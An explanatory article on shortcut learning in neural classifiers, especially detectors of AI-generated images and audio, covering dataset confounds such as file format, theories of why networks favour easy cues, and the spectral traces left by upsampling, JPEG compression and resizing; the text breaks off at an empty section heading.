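# Shortcut learning in classifiers: relying on traces of the source instead of stable cues

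## What a shortcut is, and which traces count as one

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine-learning model gives the right answers on its test for reasons that stop holding once conditions change. It particularly affects classifiers, which are programs that sort images, recordings or other files into categories. Most classifiers today are neural networks. Training adjusts a network's internal weights until its outputs match the labels on a large set of examples, but does not specify which features of the examples the network should use. If most photographs of cows show grass, grass predicts the label "cow" nearly as well as the animal does, and a network that relies on grass will miss a cow on a beach.

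Some shortcuts lie outside the content of the picture or recording. Every file carries source traces, regularities that reveal where it came from or how it was made or processed. Examples can include a compression setting or the length of the silence before a speaker begins. These traces matter most for detectors, the classifiers that decide whether an image or recording is real or AI-generated. Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026) note in *BIAS-ID* that people can no longer reliably tell generated images from real ones, which creates opportunities for fraud and disinformation. Detectors score very well in controlled tests but often much worse on files from the open internet, and shortcuts are one likely reason.

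### Rules that pass the test and fail afterwards

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data drawn like the training data but fails when conditions change. Later work on detectors has adopted this definition. Researchers ordinarily collect one body of data and split it at random into training and test sets. Both sets then share any accidental patterns introduced by the collection, so a rule that exploits those patterns scores as well as a rule that captures what the classifier is meant to recognize. Only data that differs systematically from the training set, called out-of-distribution data, can distinguish the two rules.

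Geirhos and colleagues showed this with a toy problem in which they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the problem: look at the shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or look at the position. The network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. People expect the network to use shape because they know what the labels mean, but nothing in the training data marked shape as the right rule.

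The same failure has an older name, the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic at exhibitions in Germany in the early twentieth century. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to involuntary cues in the questioner's body language.

Researchers also use the terms "spurious correlation" and "confounder", and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that usage is mostly informal. A dataset is confounded when a feature and a label occur together because of how someone collected the data, although neither determines the other. A shortcut is a learned rule that relies on such a feature, and a network trained on confounded data may or may not learn one. The alternative is to rely on an invariant cue, a feature whose relation to the label stays the same across sources and conditions.

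### The arithmetic of a shortcut

Suppose a developer trains a detector on a collection in which 95% of the real images and 5% of the fakes are JPEGs, the usual compressed format for photographs. The rule "JPEG means real" then classifies 95% of the real images and 95% of the fakes correctly. A test set from the same collection gives the same result. The developer then releases the detector on a website where 95% of both the real and the fake images are JPEGs. The rule still classifies 95% of the real images correctly, but it recognises only the 5% of fakes that are in another format.

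| | Real images in JPEG | Fakes in JPEG | Real images right | Fakes right | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and matching test | 95% | 5% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| In use | 95% | 95% | 95% | 5% | 50% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so a coin toss would score 50%. The rule stayed the same, and only the share of JPEGs among the fakes changed.

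Most detectors produce a score for each file, and the user chooses the threshold above which a file counts as fake. Two measures summarise performance without fixing that threshold in advance. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a detector scores a random fake above a random real file. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If ties count as half, the JPEG rule has an AUC of 0.95 on the training collection and 0.5 on the website. Speech research more often uses the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally frequent. At an EER of 5%, the detector flags 5% of genuine recordings as fake and misses 5% of fakes.

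The example is close to real datasets. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) explains that cameras and websites usually store photographs as JPEGs, while dataset builders often save generated images as PNGs, a lossless format. Even an all-JPEG collection can have the problem. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a test set of real and AI-generated faces in which all the real images shared one quantisation table and all the generated images shared another. This table is the list of numbers in a JPEG's header that sets how coarsely the format rounds off detail, so a program could have sorted the two classes perfectly from the headers alone. One detector reached an AUC of 0.9961 on these faces, and the researchers concluded that they could not tell how much of that figure came from traces of the generator and how much from compression.

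### Recognition and detection are different tasks

Compressing a photograph of a cow, shrinking it or saving it in another format doesn't change the correct label. The same is true of an X-ray that shows a lung infection. In object recognition and diagnosis, the ideal classifier would therefore ignore all source traces.

Detectors of generated media cannot follow that advice, because they need traces of a file's source to work. Ricker and colleagues observe that generated images often look just like real ones, so a detector has to rely on faint low-level patterns left by the camera or the generator. Compression and resizing leave similarly faint marks, and they can also alter or erase the generator's marks.

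The evidence is also less stable than a cow's shape. A trace of one generator may be absent from the next because of how generators are built.

### How generators turn a code into pixels or sound

Most generators use a network to expand a compact internal code into a full image or recording. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which the code is a list of random numbers. A generator network turns the numbers into an image, and a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability that an image came from the training data. The two train against each other. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that in the ideal case the generator reproduces the distribution of the real data exactly, so the discriminator assigns every image a probability of one half. No detector could then tell generated images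 from real ones. Real generators fall short of this ideal because any given network can produce only a limited family of distributions.

*Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Radford, Metz and Chintala, 2015) describes an image generator whose structure shows where traces can enter. The generator projects 100 random numbers onto a small grid, then enlarges it in four steps to a 64-by-64-pixel image. Each step is an upsampling convolution, which increases the number of grid positions and computes the new values from neighbouring ones, using the same learned weights everywhere in the image. Any regularity those weights introduce can therefore recur across the image, and in every image the generator makes.

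Latent diffusion models generate a compressed version of an image with one network and convert it into pixels with another. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first trained an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent code, and its decoder reconstructs the image from that code. With a downsampling factor of 8, an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. They then trained a second network to remove noise from such codes. To generate an image, this network starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step, and the decoder then turns the resulting code into pixels in a single pass. Developers can train an autoencoder once and reuse it for many diffusion models, so different generators may share a decoder.

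Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *PiD* that this is still the standard design for text-to-image systems. Autoregressive image generators, which predict an image piece by piece much as a language model predicts words, also need a decoder. But some recent diffusion models work directly on pixels and have no latent code. Lu and colleagues replace the usual decoder with a diffusion model that produces the pixels and enlarges the image in one operation. A developer could therefore keep the same generator and change the component that produces the final pixels.

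Audio has a close parallel in the neural codec, a learned compression system for sound. *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression* (Défossez, Copet and colleagues, 2022) describes EnCodec, which has an encoder, a quantiser and a decoder. For audio at 24,000 samples per second, the encoder produces one code step for every 320 samples, or 75 per second. The quantiser replaces each step with the nearest entry from a codebook of 1,024 entries, then uses a second codebook for the remaining difference, and so on. The decoder adds up the chosen entries and expands them into a waveform with upsampling convolutions. A generator, such as the music system in *Shao* (2026), can predict the codebook entries and use the decoder to turn them into sound.

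The same decoders also process genuine material. Compressing a real recording with a neural codec, or passing a real photograph through an autoencoder, leaves the decoder's marks on authentic content.

### Three kinds of trace

A useful division comes from research on synthetic speech. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, sort the influences on a recording by how they relate to the label, and formalise the scheme as a causal graph. In plain words it has these parts:

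- Generation traces come from the synthesis process itself. An example is an irregularity in the phase of the sound waves from a vocoder, the component of a speech synthesiser that produces the waveform.
- Processing traces come from steps incidental to synthesis, such as trimming the pauses or adjusting the peak volume. They predict the label only because the dataset's makers processed real and fake files differently.
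- Channel effects, such as the distortion of a telephone line, strike real and fake files alike and carry no information about the label.

A trace's category depends on its relation to the label, not on the type of operation that produced it. For example, JPEG compression is a processing trace tied to the label if only the real images in a dataset are JPEGs, but it is a channel effect if a website recompresses every upload.

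Rubio and colleagues use the term shortcut only for reliance on processing traces tied to the label. They use domain shift for the loss of accuracy that a new channel causes in almost any detector, including one that learned the right features. Either can lower accuracy on new data, so a drop alone doesn't show which one happened. The detectors in *Fusion Under Component Failure* did badly on a second set of images, all of them screenshots that had been rescaled and recompressed in the same way. This processing erased the difference in compression between the classes, but it also moved the images far from the training data, and the researchers judged both explanations equally consistent with the result.

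Generation traces are harder to classify as shortcuts or stable cues. Rubio and colleagues treat them as robust features that a detector should learn, common to synthetic speech whatever the implementation. Evidence from images suggests that many are much more specific. *Déjà VAE* (2026) finds that autoencoder traces are specific to the exact decoder. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), the detector B-Free, trained on images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, correctly classified 98.9% of images in the test on Stable Diffusion 1.3, 92.9% in the test on Google's Nano Banana Pro, and 60.2% in the test on OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5.

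The training data can steer a detector towards one family of traces. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) made fakes by passing real photographs through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1, and a detector trained on these copies did better on diffusion models than on GANs. The pattern reversed when the copies came from a GAN-based upscaling network. But whether a generator has a latent decoder does not explain everything. The system in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) had most difficulty with two generators that work directly on pixels, yet it caught a third generator from that lineage, Imagen 3, nearly perfectly. The paper suggests, without having tested it, that the particular upsampling method may matter, along with how often each family appeared in recent training data.

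Whether relying on one decoder's trace is a shortcut therefore depends on what the detector is for. The trace is legitimate evidence for detecting Stable Diffusion images, but relying on it to detect any AI-generated image is a shortcut as Geirhos and colleagues define it, because the rule passes tests on familiar generators and fails on new ones. It is still a better rule than "JPEG means real", because the trace is causally linked to synthesis. Finding it therefore reveals something about how the file was made, but its absence does not show that a photograph is authentic.

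### Bias and lack of robustness

Ricker and colleagues distinguish two reasons why detectors can lose the same amount of accuracy on compressed images. A detector lacks robustness when a change such as compression destroys the traces it needs or makes the images too different from its training data. Its scores for real images then rise and its scores for fakes fall, both towards the middle of the scale. A detector is biased when its training data contained an unintended difference between the classes. The change then shifts the scores for real and fake images towards the same class.

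They demonstrated this by training one type of detector in three ways on 800 real photographs and 800 matching fakes. The first detector was trained with JPEG compression of random strength applied to both classes, and its scores stayed fairly stable. Only very strong compression moved them, and it moved the two classes in opposite directions, as one would expect when compression removes the evidence a detector relies on. The second was trained on compressed real images and uncompressed fakes. Stronger compression at test time pushed all its scores towards "real", so a forger could evade it by saving a fake as a JPEG. The third was trained on compressed fakes and uncompressed real images. Stronger compression pushed its scores towards "fake", so it would have wrongly labelled honest photographers' compressed images as fakes.

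The remedies differ too. Processing real and fake training images the same way can usually prevent a bias. Training on degraded images makes a classifier more robust, up to a point, but no training can recover traces that compression has erased.

Accuracy and AUC can fail to reveal a bias. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not change if every score shifts towards "real" and the order stays the same, even though a user with a fixed threshold then misses more fakes. Ricker and colleagues found such a case in AIDE, a detector from 2025. Compression shifted its scores towards "real", while its average accuracy and AUC on their main test images rose. They therefore measure how far each change shifts the scores themselves.

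A confounded test set can mislead in a similar way. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) examines GenImage, a benchmark that stores photographs as JPEGs and fakes as PNGs. Heavily compressing all the images raised one detection method's AUC by 0.022, which seemed to show that compression made fakes easier to detect. The photographs had already lost detail to JPEG, so the extra compression initially changed them less than the fakes. Re-encoding both classes at the same quality beforehand reduced the gain to 0.011, and nearly all of that came from one generator, BigGAN, whose small, enlarged images react unusually to compression.

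## Why training settles on the easier cue

When a dataset is confounded, at least two rules fit it, and training settles on one of them or on a mixture. The outcome depends partly on how well each cue predicts the label and partly on how easily a network can extract it from raw pixels or sound samples. A network can come to rely on the easier cue even if that cue predicts the label less well.

### Predictivity and availability

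Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call these two properties predictivity and availability in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They built artificial datasets in which they could change one and hold the other fixed.

Each example had a class, +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, one for the core feature (the cue the network is meant to use) and one for the shortcut. The researchers drew both numbers from bell curves centred above zero for one class and below zero for the other, so the sign of either number can be used to guess the class. Predictivity is the share of examples for which that guess is right. The researchers fixed it at 0.9 for the core feature and never set it higher for the shortcut.

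The network's input was a list of 100 values computed from the two hidden numbers. The researchers multiplied each hidden number by its own random pattern of 100 values and added the two results. To make the shortcut more available, they multiplied its pattern by a larger factor, called the amplification. This imitates a signal that is stronger or recurs in more places. In other experiments, they first passed a feature through layers of a random network, so that the classifier had to undo a more complicated transformation to recover it.

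Some reliance on the shortcut is reasonable because the shortcut does predict the label, so Hermann and colleagues measured only the excess. They tested each trained network on a 30-by-30 grid of combinations of the two hidden numbers and recorded how much more closely its decisions followed the shortcut than the core feature. They then subtracted the same figure for the statistically optimal classifier. The difference, called the shortcut bias, ranges from −1 to 1, and zero means that the network relies on the shortcut exactly as much as the optimal classifier does.

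When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied more on the more available one. They also relied too heavily on a shortcut with a predictivity of only 0.85 when its amplification was 64 times that of the core feature. Deeper networks had a larger bias on the same data. Purely linear networks had little bias, but it was clear in networks that, like most, apply a nonlinear function between layers, such as the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero.

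Hermann and colleagues derived a formula for the trade-off in a very wide two-layer ReLU network. The network is more sensitive to the feature whose amplification, multiplied by the distance of its class centres from zero, is larger. That distance is 1.28 for a predictivity of 0.9 and 1.04 for a predictivity of 0.85, so by this formula the less predictive feature dominates once its amplification is about 1.24 times as large as the other's. This figure is only a rough guide because the derivation assumes that examples barely vary around their class centres.

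The effect also appeared in images. The researchers drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. The image classifier ResNet-18 relied too much on the larger shape, even when its colour was the poorer predictor. They ran a more realistic test on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds that usually match the species' habitat. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the classifier more accurate on birds in the wrong habitat.

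Availability is harder to define than predictivity. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) adopts both terms but notes the lack of a unique mathematical definition, and uses the number of bits a network must combine to compute the feature as a stand-in. Without an independent measure, the explanation risks becoming circular, because a network's reliance on a cue would be the only evidence that the cue was available.

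### Simplicity bias

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) proposed one such measure, the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as possible using a given feature. If the feature is high for one class and low for the other, the boundary needs one piece. If the classes alternate along the feature in seven bands, it needs six.

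In one experiment, a simple feature predicted the label 95% of the time, and each of several seven-band features predicted it perfectly. The networks reached about 95% accuracy on test data, and scrambling the simple feature reduced them to chance. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100%, so they were able to learn the others. An extensive search over training settings did not help when the simple feature was present. The bias therefore lowered accuracy even on data from the same distribution as the training data, where a shortcut usually does no harm.

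Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten 0 above every photograph of a car and a handwritten 1 above every photograph of a truck. Four standard image classifiers trained on these images relied only on the digits, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the same photographs without the digits.

They also proved that a simple network behaves this way on a small problem. One feature is −1 for one class and +1 for the other. A second feature is 0 for one class and either −1 or +1 for the other, so it also determines the label, but separating the classes with it takes two thresholds. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, explain the core of the proof. Every example pushes the first feature's weight in the same direction, so that weight grows steadily. The pushes on the second feature's weight differ in sign and largely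 cancel, so it stays near its starting value.

This evidence comes from artificial or partly artificial data. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) attribute this reliance on artificial data to the lack of a general definition of a feature, which makes the claim hard to test on ordinary photographs.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe the preference as a trade-off between the length of the rule's description and the length of the extra information needed to recover the labels from the rule. Suppose a simple rule takes 100 bits to describe and is right 95% of the time, while an accurate rule takes 5,000 bits and is always right. Correcting the simple rule's mistakes takes about 0.29 bits per example, so the accurate rule has the shorter total length after about 17,000 examples.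 More data can thus rule out a simple shortcut that makes mistakes. But if the shortcut is never wrong in the training data, it needs no corrections, and its total length stays shorter however much data is added from the same source.

### Gradient starvation

An easy cue can also slow the learning of a harder one by reducing the error that drives training. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation.

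The usual loss for two classes is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)). The margin m is the network's output multiplied by the correct label, +1 or −1, so a large positive margin means a confident correct answer. Training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss, and for every weight this effect contains the factor 1/(1 + e^m), which shrinks as the margin grows.

| Margin | Probability given to the correct label | Gradient weight | Share of the starting signal |
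|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.500 | 100% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.269 | 54% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.119 | 24% |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 3.6% |

If the easy cue alone brings an example to a margin of 4, that example then contributes only about one twenty-eighth of its original training signal to learning anything else, including the harder cue. The network may still need the harder cue on future data, but learning it would now reduce the loss on this example only slightly.

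Some of the training signal remains when a cue has exceptions. If a yes-or-no cue is right for 95% of examples and a network fits it as well as possible, each example that follows the cue has a gradient weight of 0.05, and each exception has a weight of 0.95. The average weight is 0.095, about a fifth of its starting value, and half of the total comes from the exceptions. If the dataset has no exceptions, the margins can keep growing and the signal keeps falling.

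In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) formally defined the effect: one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens when two features of unequal strength interact during training. The proof covers two classes, two features and a very wide network that behaves almost linearly in its weights. In a small demonstration, they trained a network on two curved groups of points. Shifting the groups slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them, made the network ignore the vertical axis. Longer training and several standard remedies did not change this.

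Their experiment on coloured handwritten digits is less clear-cut. The network had to tell low digits from high ones, and colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of training examples but only 10% of test examples. Accuracy was 91.1% in training and 23.7% in the test. However, the researchers had deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the digits, so shape could predict at most 75% of the labels. In training, colour was both the better predictor and the easier cue to learn, so starvation may not explain the whole result. Hermann and colleagues make a related criticism, that the theory's measure of a feature's strength mixes predictivity with availability.

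Starvation can also be useful. Pezeshki and colleagues note that ignoring weaker features may protect a network from fitting accidents of the training set, if the easy cue keeps working on new data. The easy cue also doesn't always stay dominant. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks on a similar coloured-digit task and found that colour dominated early but shape took over later. Adding random noise to the images strengthened the shortcut bias, and training on smaller batches of examples weakened it. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) applies the idea to language models to explain why they may learn grammatical patterns before meaning.

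### Learning speed and the neural tangent kernel

A more general account of why networks learn some cues first uses the neural tangent kernel, a table with an entry for every pair of examples, such as two photographs of birds over water. Each entry measures how much a small training step on one example changes the network's output for the other.

In a very wide network, the table hardly changes during training. It can then be split into independent patterns, called eigenfunctions, each of which gives every example a value. One pattern might be positive for water backgrounds and negative for land. Each pattern also has an eigenvalue. With a squared-error loss, the error along a pattern shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue, so the network learns patterns with larger eigenvalues faster. If one eigenvalue is ten times another, the slower pattern still has 63% of its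 error when the faster one has 1% left.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) argues that shortcuts are the patterns with the largest eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It proves this for linear networks on data that fall into clusters of unequal size. In the paper's version of Waterbirds, for instance, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 5% over land. Larger clusters produce larger eigenvalues, so the network first learns the patterns that fit those clusters.

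They also calculated how much weight each cluster's direction keeps after training. If the cluster centres are at right angles to one another and at distance 1 from the origin, the weight is p/(v + p), where p is the cluster's share of the data and v is the average variance within clusters. The table compares a cluster holding 45% of the data with one holding 5%.

| Variance within clusters | Weight for the 45% cluster | Weight for the 5% cluster |
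|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The large cluster has about two and a half times the influence of the small one when variance is moderate, but the difference disappears when there is almost no variance.

This seems to conflict with the finding that linear networks have no availability bias. Part of the explanation is that Hermann and colleagues' proof assumed very little variance. Lim and colleagues point out that the effect of cluster size vanishes under that assumption. The two groups also measured different things. Hermann and colleagues asked whether amplifying a feature makes a network rely on it more than the optimal classifier would. Lim and colleagues asked how strongly the largest clusters influence the best linear fit to the training data. A linear network can match that fit exactly, with no excess reliance, and still fail on new data in which the clusters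 have different sizes. This difference also explains why linear networks had little bias in Hermann and colleagues' experiments, even though the examples varied considerably.

To test the account on a larger network, Lim and colleagues measured the availability of a set of labels by how closely it lined up with the kernel's leading patterns. In a pretrained ResNet-18, shortcut labels scored higher than the true labels on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. But they had found the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's own predictions, which makes this result less surprising. A cleaner test used handwritten digits with a small patch in the corner that predicted the label. The patch's availability rose as it grew from one pixel to 7 by 7.

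How quickly a classifier learns a feature does not fully predict how much that feature influences the trained model. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that a feature with a larger magnitude is faster to learn but can end up with a smaller weight.

### Low-frequency shortcuts in texture tasks

Şirin and colleagues looked for the same preference in tasks where the useful evidence is fine texture, including identifying fabrics, types of ground, AI-generated images and tissue under a microscope. They split each image into wave patterns of different frequencies, from low ones that carry gradual changes such as shading to high ones that carry fine detail. They then removed the lowest frequencies step by step from both training and test images, and trained a new network at each step.

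Removing only the lowest frequency component from photographs of 40 types of ground raised ResNet-50's average accuracy from 69.0% to 76.0%. Across the texture tasks, the gains reached 10 percentage points on ordinary test images and 40 points on images with artificial fog. The networks had been relying on shading although the finer detail was more informative, much as Shah and colleagues' networks had relied on a feature that was right 95% of the time. Shrinking the ground photographs from 224 to 56 pixels a side made the problem worse, raising the lowest component's contribution to accuracy from 28% to 47%.

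Removing low frequencies did not always help. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches, did not benefit on the fabric task, and ordinary accuracy fell slightly on galaxy and satellite images, where gradual variations carry useful information.

For AI-generated images, the researchers trained a detector on output from the generator Midjourney and tested it on images from another generator, GLIDE. Removing low frequencies improved accuracy by up to 25 points. However, the images came from GenImage, where real and generated images differ in file format, so the remaining fine detail may also have contained compression traces that both tests shared. The improvement therefore does not establish that the detector had switched to generation traces.

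### Where the network loses the useful cue

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) asked which parts of a network are responsible for a shortcut. They used three datasets: small photographs of objects with a digit watermark that matched the class, birds on matching backgrounds, and faces in which gender matched hair colour. They divided four types of network into six blocks each, and trained some blocks on data with the shortcut and others on clean data. They then compared the error rates of these mixed networks on clean test images to measure how much each block contributed.

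The shortcut increased errors on clean test images. A ResNet-18 trained with a strong watermark that matched the class in 127 of every 128 images had an error rate of 25.3%, compared with 4.3% for one trained on clean data. When only 15 of every 16 training images matched, the error rate was 11.5%. Having more exceptions reduced the harm, as we would expect from gradient starvation.

The networks encoded the watermark mostly in their early and middle blocks, and the gender cue later, mainly in the second-to-last block. The useful feature was lost mainly in the final block, a single layer that combines the features into a decision. With the most consistent shortcuts, this block accounted for 66.9% to 87.9% of the loss. Retraining it on clean data removed most of the extra errors, which means that much of the useful information was still present in the earlier blocks but the final layer made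 little use of it. Some remedies therefore retrain only the last layer. However, the networks studied here had already learned general visual features from a large collection of photographs, and a network trained from scratch might have had less to recover.

### Why source traces are likely to win

None of these experiments directly varied the availability of a compression or generator trace, so applying their results to source traces is an inference. Several properties of these traces suggest that they are also the easier cue. An animal fills only part of a photograph, and its position and pose vary, whereas compression or a generator's decoder can mark every region of every file it processes. In Hermann and colleagues' terms, such repetition amplifies a feature. Their experiments with larger shapes, and Lim and colleagues' experiments with larger patches, support the comparison. A network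 may also be able to recognise a repeated trace from a small region, without combining distant parts of the image.

Source traces can also be unusually predictive. If file format perfectly separates real images from fakes in the training data, the signal for learning other cues keeps shrinking as training continues. More data from the same collection doesn't restore it.

Other properties make source traces harder to learn. Many are faint, so training amplifies them less, and many lie in the fine detail that Şirin and colleagues' networks neglected in favour of shading. A classifier will therefore not always favour a source trace over other cues. In a detector, the useful evidence is often a source trace too, and a consistent difference in file format can keep the detector from learning the marks left by the generator. Even a detector that does learn those marks may learn nothing about authentic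 files and label a file "real" whenever it doesn't find them.

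## The traces that generators, compression and resizing leave

Most source traces are regular patterns too faint to see or hear. They are easier to find in a file's spectrum, which shows how much of the signal lies at each frequency. Audio frequency is measured in cycles per second, or hertz (Hz), and image frequency in cycles per pixel. A pattern that repeats every eight pixels produces narrow peaks at 1/8 of a cycle per pixel and at multiples of that frequency.

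### Peaks from upsampling

Many decoders use transposed convolutions to turn a short code into many pixels or sound samples. A transposed convolution with stride k inserts k − 1 zeros after every value, then slides a short learned filter over the result. *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025) shows mathematically how these zeros create peaks in the frequency spectrum.

With a stride of 4, an input of 11,025 values per second becomes an output of 44,100 values per second, the rate used on CDs. The spectrum of any sampled signal repeats at intervals of its sampling rate, so the input's spectrum repeats every 11,025 Hz. The input can only represent frequencies up to half its sampling rate, about 5,512 Hz, so the repeats lie out of range. Inserting zeros doesn't change the spectrum, but it raises the limit to 22,050 Hz, which brings copies of the original spectrum within the signal's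 range.

The copies contain peaks because the signals inside a network rarely average zero. Layers add constants to their outputs, and ReLU functions remove negative values. A signal's average counts as energy at 0 Hz, and every copy of the spectrum has the same peak at its centre. A layer with stride k and input sampling rate f therefore leaves peaks at

0, f, 2f, …, floor(k/2) × f

where "floor" means rounding down. That makes floor(k/2) + 1 peaks spaced f apart. In the example there are three, at 0, 11,025 and 22,050 Hz.

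For example, a constant input of 1, 1, 1 becomes 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, a pattern that repeats 11,025 times per second. If the filter has four weights, the output repeats those weights, so it is constant only if all four are equal. Training could find such a filter, but a short filter has too few weights to remove narrow peaks without also affecting nearby frequencies.

Some filter lengths also make the output uneven. *Upsampling Artifacts in Neural Audio Synthesis* (Pons, Pascual and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a filter of length 3 with a stride of 2. Neighbouring contributions overlap at every second output value, so even a filter with equal weights turns a constant input into 1, 2, 1, 2. In images, this overlap produces a checkerboard pattern.

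### Stacked layers and the position of the peaks

Decoders stack several such layers, and each layer copies the whole spectrum it receives, including the peaks from earlier layers. The neural codec EnCodec has strides of 8, 5, 4 and 2, whose product is 320, so it can leave floor(320/2) + 1 = 161 peaks. In the version for 24,000 samples per second, they lie 75 Hz apart, from 0 to 12,000 Hz. Some are stronger because every layer's input has its own constant part, which reappears at wider intervals:

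| Layer | Stride | Values per second in | Values per second out | Constant part reappears at multiples of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 75 | 600 | 75 Hz |
| 2 | 5 | 600 | 3,000 | 600 Hz |
| 3 | 4 | 3,000 | 12,000 | 3,000 Hz |
| 4 | 2 | 12,000 | 24,000 | 12,000 Hz |

The positions of the peaks depend only on the strides and sampling rates, which developers choose before training. The learned weights change the height of the peaks. *A Fourier Explanation* tested this by training the neural codec DAC four times: twice on one music collection with different random starting weights, and once on each of two other collections. The peaks appeared in the same places every time, with slightly different heights. Pons and colleagues found such tones in untrained networks with random weights. Training reduced the tones, but some were still audible in informal listening, especially in silent passages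 and with unfamiliar sounds.

The proof covers only simple chains of convolutional layers, so the evidence for more complicated networks is experimental. In *MUSEBENCH*, for example, Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) passed a single click through EnCodec. A click has a flat spectrum, but the spectrum of the decoded click had regular ripples. Music generators that use EnCodec's decoder, such as MusicGen, can leave the same pattern.

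The peaks stay at the same frequencies only if nobody alters the recording. Playing it 10% faster raises every frequency by 10%, so a peak at 11,025 Hz moves to about 12,128 Hz. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026) describes such speed changes as a simple way to defeat detectors that rely on peaks at fixed frequencies.

### JPEG compression

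JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and compresses each block separately. A cosine transform first rewrites the 64 pixel values as 64 coefficients, each of which measures the strength of one wave pattern. For pixel values I(x, y), with x and y running from 0 to 7, the coefficient for horizontal frequency u and vertical frequency v is proportional to the sum over all pixels of

I(x, y) × cos[π(x + ½)u/8] × cos[π(y + ½)v/8].

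This step loses no information. The encoder loses information when it divides each coefficient by an entry in the quantisation table and rounds the result to a whole number. The decoder later multiplies by the same entry. If the entry is 10, a coefficient of 37 becomes 4 and comes back as 40, while a coefficient of 3 becomes 0 and stays 0. The entries are usually larger for high frequencies, so fine detail loses the most information.

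JPEG compression leaves two marks in the decoded pixels. Their DCT coefficients cluster around multiples of the quantisation table's entries, which can reveal the table even when the header is gone. The encoder also rounds each block separately, so neighbouring blocks don't match exactly at their edges, creating a faint grid that repeats every eight pixels. Converting the file to PNG preserves both marks, so a dataset can consist entirely of PNGs and still contain a difference in compression between real and fake images.

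The grid leaves peaks at multiples of 1/8, and so does a decoder that enlarges its code eightfold. To avoid confusing the two, Mandelli, Vila-Portela and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Spectral Peaks*, studied generators' peaks only in uncompressed images.

A generator can also learn the grid from its training photographs and reproduce it in images that nobody has compressed. Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing properties of synthetic images*, found the grid in the output of two diffusion models trained on bedroom photographs that had all been saved as JPEGs at quality 75. The same two types of model did not produce it when trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection in which the grid was barely visible.

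### Resizing

Enlarging an image means calculating pixels that were not in the original. Doubling a row of pixels with the values 10, 14 and 12 by linear interpolation gives 10, 12, 14, 13, 12. Each new pixel is the average of its neighbours, but the original pixels usually are not. The 14, for example, differs from the average of 12 and 13 by 1.5. If a program predicts every pixel from its neighbours, its error is therefore zero at every second pixel. This regular pattern produces a peak in the spectrum of the errors. The interval depends on the enlargement factor; at a factor of 1.5, the pattern repeats every three pixels.

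Pons and colleagues point out that interpolation is equivalent to inserting zeros and then applying a fixed filter. Resizing software and generators therefore perform closely related operations, and a resized photograph can carry a periodic trace even if no generator produced or altered it. However, linear interpolation keeps a constant input constant, so it doesn't create the peaks that a transposed convolution creates from a signal's average. Instead, it weakens high frequencies.

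Resizing also changes traces already in the image. Shrinking an image from 1,024 to 768 pixels a side makes a pattern that repeated every eight pixels repeat every six, and it discards the finest detail. When Corvi and colleagues blurred, sharpened, resized or compressed images from Stable Diffusion, most of the remaining patterns bore little resemblance to the original. Strong JPEG compression hid the generator's pattern completely.

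### Sensor noise in photographs

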